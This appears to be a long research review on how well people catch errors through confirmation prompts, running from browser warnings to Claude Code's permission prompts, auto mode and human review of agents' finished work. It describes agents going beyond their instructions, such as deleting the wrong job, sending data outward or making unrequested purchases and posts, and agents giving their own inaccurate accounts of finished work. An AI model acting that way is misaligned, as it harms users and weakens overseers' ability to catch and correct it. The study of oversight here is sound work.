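The remedy depends on whether people have stopped noticing prompts or are tired of deciding. A new design can make a familiar prompt noticeable again, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions. Asking less often should help with both problems. Most studies record only what people click, which doesn't show whether they overlooked the prompt, were tired of deciding, or considered the risk and judged it to be small.

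### Three weeks of warnings

Habituation to security warnings begins early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated warnings. Activity in visual areas had dropped sharply by the second viewing, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better.

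Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over five days, showing them 40 warnings four times a day while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others varied in colour, symbol or animation. Attention fell within each session and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week. It declined less for the changing warnings.

People can look at a warning less and still make the right decision, so the same researchers also ran a field experiment that measured decisions. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an app store built for the study. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these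 four permissions. Each saw about five permission lists a day on their own phone.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those whose design kept changing rejected 76%.

These percentages are catch rates, and they come from people who knew the right answer. With the fixed design, the share of dangerous apps that got through rose from 13% to 45%. Habituation may not explain the whole decline in catch rates. The students had to find three apps a day, so each rejection took extra time, and they may have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. On the other hand, more than a third of the lists they saw contained a forbidden permission, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a caller whose voice agent is wrong once in 20 times.

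The students rejected more forbidden apps after a break of at least a day. People who call a voice agent only occasionally will therefore probably stay more alert than someone who orders groceries through one every evening, whose situation is more like that of the students in the third week.

### Banners that look like something else

People can be habituated to a prompt they have never seen if it resembles one they have. *Trained to accept?* reports a 2010 experiment in which Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent request. Users agreed more often the more the request looked like a software licence agreement, the long text people must accept before installing a program. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, reduced the share who agreed.

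Böhme and Köpsell infer that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything in that format. This fits their results, but it is an interpretation, because their experiment didn't vary how many agreements each person had seen before. If it is right, callers may already have a habit of agreeing the first time they talk to a voice agent. "Do you agree to continue?" sounds like the recorded notices people sit through before getting what they called for.

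The design of a cookie banner can strongly affect whether people agree to tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the banners on a German shopping site and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. More visitors agreed to tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting the accept button or ticking the boxes in advance also had a large effect. Visitors presumably had much the same views on privacy whichever banner they saw, so many of their clicks are weak evidence of those views.

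In a smaller experiment, Machuletz and Böhme (2019, *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*) showed consent dialogs to 150 university students in two countries. Those who saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once agreed to more purposes than other students, were worse at recalling their choice, and were more likely to regret it when told what it was. A voice agent that asks a single "Shall I go ahead?" for a flight change, a seat fee and a newsletter similarly invites callers to accept everything at once.

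The European Commission has cited consent fatigue as a reason to change the rules on cookies. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of legal amendments proposed in November 2025, would require sites to let visitors refuse cookies with one click and to wait at least six months before asking again. It would also exempt some uses from the consent requirement, such as counting a site's own visitors, and require sites to respect a choice that people set once in their browser. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree to it.

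People should have more attention for each request if there are fewer of them, so a voice agent can skip confirmation for harmless steps, such as looking up a booking. A choice made in advance is harder to apply to actions that differ every time. A traveller can tell an airline once that he never wants insurance, but he can't reasonably approve all future flight changes that way.

### Warnings that people obey

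In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked whether people ignore browser warnings, as they would if repetition made them ignore every prompt. They used records of 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data, and counted how often people clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
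|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake built to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, so the share of people who turned back after seeing one, 77% to 93%, is close to a catch rate. Air traffic controllers near airports caught less, correcting 60% of wrong read-backs.

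The third kind, the SSL warning, is often a false alarm. It appears when a site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity, fails the browser's checks. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. Someone who clicks through may be careless or may know that the site is safe.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of user fatigue with Chrome's SSL warnings. People dismissed the most common type more often and faster than the others.

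| Problem with the certificate | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of click-throughs came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised issuer | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

Another explanation is that a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it, while an expired certificate surprises people on a site that worked yesterday. Chrome also didn't remember earlier decisions at the time, so someone who judged one such site safe and visited it nine times counted as nine click-throughs. Firefox could store the decision and stop asking, which may explain part of the gap between the two browsers.

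Skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be technically experienced, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, while those on Windows clicked through 9%, although Linux offers no extra protection against a fake site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that experts may feel safer, be more curious or find warnings patronising. But in the interviews about Latino health, graduates were much better than others at rejecting a false suggestion. Education may help people understand a question without making them willing to heed a warning.

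A browser shows a malware warning only when it has evidence of danger, so users learn something from seeing one. But if a voice agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" before every booking, users can't tell from the prompt which bookings need checking. The agent could reserve a distinct warning for actions it has reason to doubt, such as a transfer ten times larger than usual. That doesn't help when the agent is wrong and doesn't suspect it, for example when it has misread the fare rules.

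### Obeying without understanding

Design accounts for much of the difference between warnings that people obey and warnings they ignore. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, and the click-through rate fell from 68% to 56%. They estimate that design explains between a third and a half of the browsers' gap in click-through rates. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's own warning made no useful difference.

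A simple extra step made little difference either. Users had to click twice to get past the copied warning, and 98% of those who clicked once clicked again. Firefox's own warning had a further step, a dialog with details of the certificate problem, and about 15% of people turned back there. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks only add effort. If so, a voice agent gains little by following "Shall I go ahead?" with "Are you sure?" unless the second question includes something new, such as the price.

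Google then redesigned Chrome's warning, and *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports the results. The new version replaced technical terms with plain words, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". In a field experiment, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 31% to 58%. With the new wording in the old design, the rate was 32%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the buttons and layout. After the general release, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and about four months later it was 61%. Most users saw no more than one such warning a month, which probably left little room for habituation.

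The improvement in behaviour didn't depend on people understanding the danger. The team asked separate groups which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malicious software. The first answer is correct, and 49% of people chose it with the new text and 38% with the old, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

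The earlier model divided callers into those who can judge an action and those who guess. In those terms, the redesign changed how the second group guessed. This helps with a browser warning, because turning back is the safe choice and users usually lose little by it. The same approach would work very badly for a voice agent whose proposals are right 95% of the time. If callers refused 58% of all proposals regardless of whether they were correct, they would turn down about 550 of the 950 correct actions in every 1,000.

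### Permissions people can't judge

App permissions are closer to a voice agent's confirmation prompts, because most requests are legitimate and the user has to spot the exceptions. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the lists that Android phones then displayed before installing an app. In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% reported looking at the permissions the last time they installed something. The team also observed 24 people in person as they installed an app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of the ten who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. Fatigue could explain why those three stopped, but more participants had never noticed the list at all.

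Reading the list of permissions wouldn't have helped most people much. Only 2.6% of survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Those who said they looked at permissions got 30% of answers right, compared with 19% for the rest. One permission, listed under the heading "Services that cost you money", let an app place phone calls. Almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as knew it was about calls.

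Android has since moved many of these requests to the moment when an app first needs something, such as the camera, which gives users more context. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, argues that prompts work when people can judge both what they gain and how someone might abuse the access. Users understand that someone could spy on them through a camera, but they are much less likely to know that a site can use the list of fonts on their computer to recognise them later.

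The guidance recommends replacing many prompts with a choice that the task requires anyway. For example, instead of asking the user to give a site access to all their fonts, the browser can let them pick one, and the site learns only about that one. A voice agent could likewise state the amount, ask "Which card should I use?" and treat the answer as permission to charge that card. The caller has to think about the payment to answer, but choosing a card doesn't show that they know whether the charge is correct.

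In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with AI agents. They recruited 205 Americans online to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants first worked out what data the assistant would need for certain tasks. They then made 20 decisions about whether it could share data with a tool such as a travel booking service, either once or always. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require. Every question included a warning to watch for this.

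The researchers compared each decision with what the task required and with what the participant believed it required.

| Was the data needed? | Did the participant think so? | Shared | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% | 11% |
| Yes | No | 67% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 78% | 22% |
| No | No | 38% | 62% |

Participants who recognised unneeded data caught 62% of the improper requests, compared with 22% for those who didn't recognise it. When participants misjudged what a task required, they did worse than random, refusing a third of the data the assistant needed and about a fifth of the data it didn't need.

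Participants who recognised that data was unnecessary still shared it 38% of the time. Some may not have minded sharing it. Participants often gave unneeded but harmless details, such as the name of an online workspace, but were far more guarded with passport and social security numbers, sometimes withholding them even when the task required them. The scenarios were also imaginary, so mistakes had no real consequences, though the repeated warnings probably made participants more careful than usual.

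Wu and colleagues worry that constant requests would wear people out, and propose software that learns a user's preferences and answers for them. Their model predicted participants' decisions with 85% accuracy. This would mean fewer prompts, but a model that imitates a user who overshares will overshare too. The software suits matters of preference, such as whether someone minds sharing a calendar, but it can't replace a check on whether the agent needs the data.

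### Making a careless yes impossible

Some prompts hold people's attention by making them interact with the important detail. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), participants repeatedly answered the same pop-up until one of its text fields changed to contain vital information. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues. Participants were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision when the pop-up briefly blocked the usual response and drew attention to the field.

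The team varied how often people saw the pop-up before the change in a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014). With an ordinary design, the share who responded to the change fell to about a third after many repetitions. Repetition had no such effect with the two designs that forced people to interact with the field itself. The pop-ups were part of an artificial task, so the result is better evidence about attention than about how people would treat a prompt that annoyed them every day.

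Number matching protects sign-ins by requiring the user to enter a specific number. Many companies ask employees to approve each sign-in on their phone after entering a password. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee taps "approve" by mistake or to make them stop. Uber said an attacker got into a contractor's account this way in 2022.

With number matching, the sign-in screen displays a short number that the employee must type into the phone. If an attacker started the sign-in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it, so a habitual tap no longer lets the attacker in. Microsoft has required number matching for approval notifications in its Authenticator app since 2023. The method doesn't stop an attacker who phones the employee, pretends to be technical support and reads out the number.

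Number matching restores attention and also requires information that the employee has only if the sign-in is genuine, so an inattentive employee can't approve a fraudulent one by reflex. A voice agent can sometimes get the same protection by checking a bank transfer against the caller's answer to an open question, such as "How much would you like to send?" If the agent instead says "I'm about to send $4,000. Please repeat the amount", the caller can repeat the figure without considering whether it is right.

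As with read-back, this works only for facts the caller already knows, such as his destination and date, and not for the fare rules.

### Hearing the prompt instead of seeing it

Callers can't skim or reread a spoken prompt, so they have to remember the first detail of a long summary while listening to the last. Giving details only on request is unlikely to solve this, since Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

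One advantage of speech is that a caller normally has to say something before the agent acts, whereas website visitors can ignore a cookie banner and carry on reading. Half of the decisions on Chrome's SSL warnings took about two seconds or less, but a voice agent can also decline to act on a "yes" that comes before it has stated the price, and ask again afterwards. That gives the caller a chance to hear the price but doesn't ensure that he listens.

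Having to answer also puts pressure on users. If saying yes is the only quick way to finish the call, the prompt starts to resemble a licence agreement, which people accept because they can't continue otherwise. Letting users easily say "not yet" or correct one detail would reduce that pressure.

None of these experiments tested whether a changing spoken prompt holds attention as a changing visual one does. Nowrin and Vertanen's listeners did somewhat better when only the doubtful sentences were slowed down, which suggests that a change of pace can help if it marks possible errors. Changing the voice or wording at random is riskier, because regular callers learn where in the sentence to expect the amount. If the agent keeps moving it, they may pay more attention but miss the amount more easily.

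## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Cookie banners and app permissions mostly ask for access, while coding agents, like voice agents, ask before they do something on the user's behalf. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic measured how often people using its coding agent, Claude Code, stop a dangerous action. Claude Code takes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and carries it out by editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A command might run the project's tests or erase a folder.

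*Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer reads the proposed command and approves it, refuses it, or tells Claude Code to stop asking about similar commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace this arrangement with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the commands. It defended the change partly with data on how people answer the prompts.

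### What an approval rate leaves open

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

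The rate alone can't show this. If 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never looks approves 100%. With a share *e* of wrong proposals, a catch rate *d* and a false refusal rate *f*, the approval rate is

1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

When *e* is small, the catch rate hardly affects the result. Here are three invented reviewers who each see 10,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous:

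| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every danger, and is fussy | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% |
| Refuses only what is not to his taste | 0 of 100 | 300 of 9,900 | 97% |

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, an automated reviewer decides whether the agent may act outside a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI. Judged by that rate alone, it would look more careless than Claude Code's users, but it refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

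The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. The users who disliked the prompts most may also have switched to auto mode, which would change whose answers Anthropic was counting.

Both figures also exclude prompts that users had switched off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python code to run, which in practice permits almost any action. These choices are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although some users may have judged the risk worth taking.

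Developers vary in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about these requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another admitted to approving without much thought when rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, since they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

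### One dangerous command per session

For its August article, Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

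Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The students' catch rate in the app experiment was about four times as high, even after three weeks of identical warnings.

Anthropic didn't publish the testers' false refusal rate, so it isn't clear how many of the 143 recognised the danger. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their refusal rate was about 11 percentage points higher when the command was dangerous. Under the earlier model of judges and guessers, that means roughly one tester in nine could tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, their reviews would lower the share of dangerous commands among those approved from 1% to 0.89%.

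Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they were still refusing 3% of safe commands by then, their answers barely depended on whether a command was dangerous.

Habituation is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late could include more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, since the automated check blocked the same share of them however long the session had run.

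### What people add to an automated check

Anthropic also ran auto mode's automated check on the same 1,053 commands. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed 6 that the testers had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

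Requiring approval from both would stop 943 commands instead of 937, so adding human review would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People contributed little, partly because they missed so many commands and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the check. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused 6. Perhaps the commands the check allowed looked less dangerous than the ones it refused.

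This small gain would require many prompts. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed. At two seconds per prompt, that would take about 97 hours.

The order of the two reviews also matters. If people could overrule the check and answered as they did in the experiment, they would let through 800 of the 937 commands it had blocked. They might do better in practice, because requests that follow a block are rare and the block gives them a reason to be suspicious. Auto mode sometimes returns the decision to the user. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Anthropic has published no catch rate for people in that position, where their answers matter most.

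User approval could help more when the question is what the user meant. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In another case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user knows which job he meant, just as a caller knows which booking he wants to cancel. An experiment with clearly dangerous commands doesn't measure how often people catch this kind of mistake.

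### Refusing a command and refusing a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan of its intended changes before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Anthropic thinks users scrutinize plans more closely, with good reason, because a plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in sentences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, reports that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the common one-line prompt showing a raw command gives them the least.

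But plans are also largely matters of preference, which users can judge without technical insight. A developer may reject a sound plan because she wanted a smaller change or a different layout. Her rejection is little evidence that she would notice a plan that would corrupt her database. A plan also contains many decisions. If each plan contained 16, and each decision had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 39% of plans even if they examined each decision no more closely than they examine a command.

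Researchers could test the two readings by putting a clear technical mistake into a plan that otherwise suits the user. If people reject the plan, they are scrutinizing it closely, whereas if they approve it, the 39% mostly reflects taste. Without that test, the figure supports asking people about plans to find out what they want, but it does not show whether they would catch a harmful one.

Another advantage of plans is that a refusal applies to the whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of a coding agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. The researchers suggest that users should be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or everything that would lead to the same result. A caller who refuses a $90 upgrade needs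 to be able to make the same distinction, or the agent may try a different upgrade.

### Which way the experiment's limits push

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it benefits when Claude Code can work for hours without stopping. It also chose the dangerous commands and which results to publish. Any resulting bias would probably make people look worse and the check look better. The bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion, because doubling the human catch rate would only bring it to 27%.

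The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command erased it and didn't know the project well enough to see what a command would destroy. Both probably lowered the catch rate. The testers may also have lacked expertise. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them paid developers, as quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison's (2026) blog post on the announcement. If some of them couldn't read shell commands well, the 13.6% reflects ignorance as well as inattention.

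Knowing they were being studied could have made the testers more careful or less careful. People usually take more care when someone is evaluating them, but these testers could also assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage. Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a controlled environment.

One dangerous command per session is probably more than developers see in ordinary work, where they may go weeks without one. People find rare targets harder to spot, so the catch rate in daily use could be lower than 13.6%. The dangerous command also replaced the agent's real request, so it may have looked out of place. In the survey, 64% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. A real mistake tends to follow from the task and look reasonable, which also suggests that the everyday rate is lower.

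Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, which avoids the artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so sessions with manual approval may have involved riskier work. That would exaggerate the difference.

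An average is also a poor guide to how the most careful reviewers perform. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who examines every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review much more carefully than the typical tester did.

### When people expect to find something wrong

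Most people who have written about the result accept it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that people can't keep approving commands safely, and points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but two other studies from August 2026 found much higher catch rates under different conditions.

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They caught 66% of the threats on average and 88% of the obviously destructive ones. People can therefore recognise a blatant danger when they are looking for it, which suggests that most of Anthropic's testers weren't looking. However, the game's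 players probably knew more about coding than the public does, and its commands differed from those in Anthropic's test.

Vigilance also led players to block safe commands, including one that clears out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", a command that runs a script stored in the project. The script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 65% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt.

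The other study is closer to a voice agent's work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused 60% of the unrequested ones and 6% of the necessary ones.

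Both rates are known here, and the 54-point gap between them shows that people could tell the two kinds of action apart. They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They could understand every prompt, they answered only 18, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. They had to judge whether the assistant was doing something they hadn't asked for, and they could compare its actions with the tasks. A caller is in a similar position when an agent adds a service to a booking.

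The 60% refusal rate may understate how well people noticed unrequested actions, because 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many would welcome. Excluding that call, people refused 68% of the unrequested actions. They approved a public post saying that the user was travelling 21% of the time, compared with 35% for $12 travel insurance. No real money was at stake.

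Showing people fewer prompts did not lead them to refuse more of the unrequested actions. For a second group of 44 people, an automated reviewer approved 8 of the necessary actions without asking them, so 7 of the 10 prompts they saw were for unrequested actions. They refused 54% of these, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, in which case showing fewer could not have reduced it.

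A third group of 35 people first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or choose to be asked each time, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the third group saw prompts only for the kinds of action it had chosen to be asked about. People in the third group felt about as much in control as the other participants.

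## Experiments in which people review an agent's work

A developer answering Claude Code's prompts sees one command at a time and wants to get on with the job. In experiments where reviewers had the finished work and time to examine it, they did better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they still typically missed about half of the errors, often while feeling sure that nothing was wrong.

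### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a mistake that the check didn't catch, which the researchers call a silent defect.

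Participants had to pass the check before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

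Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did about each defect:

| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
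| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 failures came from people who made no further check. Most of the others did check further but never looked at the part that was wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own code.

A caller would only have to say no, not fix the mistake. The catch rate was 45% when counting the four people who recognised a defect without fixing it.

After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks as often as before, but those checks led them to the defect more often. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Callers rarely get feedback this quickly. For example, someone with a ticket for the wrong day may not find out until they reach the airport.

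### Skill and the size of the error

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. However, there were only six beginners, who fixed 2 of 12 defects, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed 8 of 14. The skill levels were also self-rated.

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for voice agents, someone who talks to them every day will be no better than a first-time caller at spotting a misread fare rule, though a human travel agent would probably be better.

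The kind of mistake mattered even more than skill. Participants fixed the missing refunds in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, but the timetable error appears only when one class ends exactly when another begins, a case few people would think to try.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often reviewers rejected correct work. In the study, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Half of the assertions were wrong, and all were written by AI models.

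The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions (the catch rate) and 74% of the right ones, which gives a false refusal rate of 26%. If only 5% of the assertions had been wrong, reviewers working at these rates would have rejected about a quarter of the right ones, and 3.5% of the assertions they approved would still have been wrong.

Plain-language explanations of the assertions brought no overall improvement. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. A voice agent's summary also explains something the caller can't easily inspect, so a misleading summary may be worse than a bare request for approval.

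Even experts miss errors, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but 29% of those off by two. Similarly, a traveller is probably more likely to question an unexpected charge of $400 than one of $12.

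### Confidence without detection

Programmers who missed a silent defect usually thought they had done well. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%) in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmer rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when programmers fixed the defect. So asking callers how sure they are would do little to help a voice agent detect missed errors.

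Showing people more of an agent's work can raise their confidence without helping them find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it,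 although the basket contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgements with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with the text (52%) and 15 of 23 with the checklist (65%). Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty.

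People who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A voice agent can create the same impression by saying "I've checked your fare, found a nonstop flight and worked out the difference". Each step sounds sensible, and the caller hears nothing that would reveal a mistake in the fare check.

In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the ordinary display and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

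| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that both extra correct judgements were about right answers. So the new display made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed one, but didn't increase the number they found. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement.

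Green ticks next to requirements marked as completed may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A voice agent's summary has the same weakness because it is also the agent's own account.

These studies give similar catch rates:

| Study | Errors caught | Correct work rejected |
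|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects fixed | 39% | not reported |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 49% | 26% |
| *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary display | 54% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 54% | 0% |

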